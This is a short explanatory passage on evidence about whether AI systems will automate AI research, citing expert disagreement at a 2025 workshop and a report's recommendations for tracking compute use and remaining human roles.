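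Timing can also rule out some causes. Popst points out that the 2024 acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers, so those tools can't have caused it. A future slowdown in compute would be a better test of what drives progress, but investors who cut spending on chips might also cut hiring, in which case the inputs would again move together.

Better data might not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop where some experts expected rapid automation of AI research and others expected a plateau. Each group could explain away evidence against its view. For example, AI models were then bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected a plateau could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the others could treat it as a software problem that developers would soon fix.

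The report recommends tracking what happens inside companies, including how they split compute between experiments designed by AI systems and those designed by people. It also suggests recording whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, people may remain essential to AI research even as the research speeds up.
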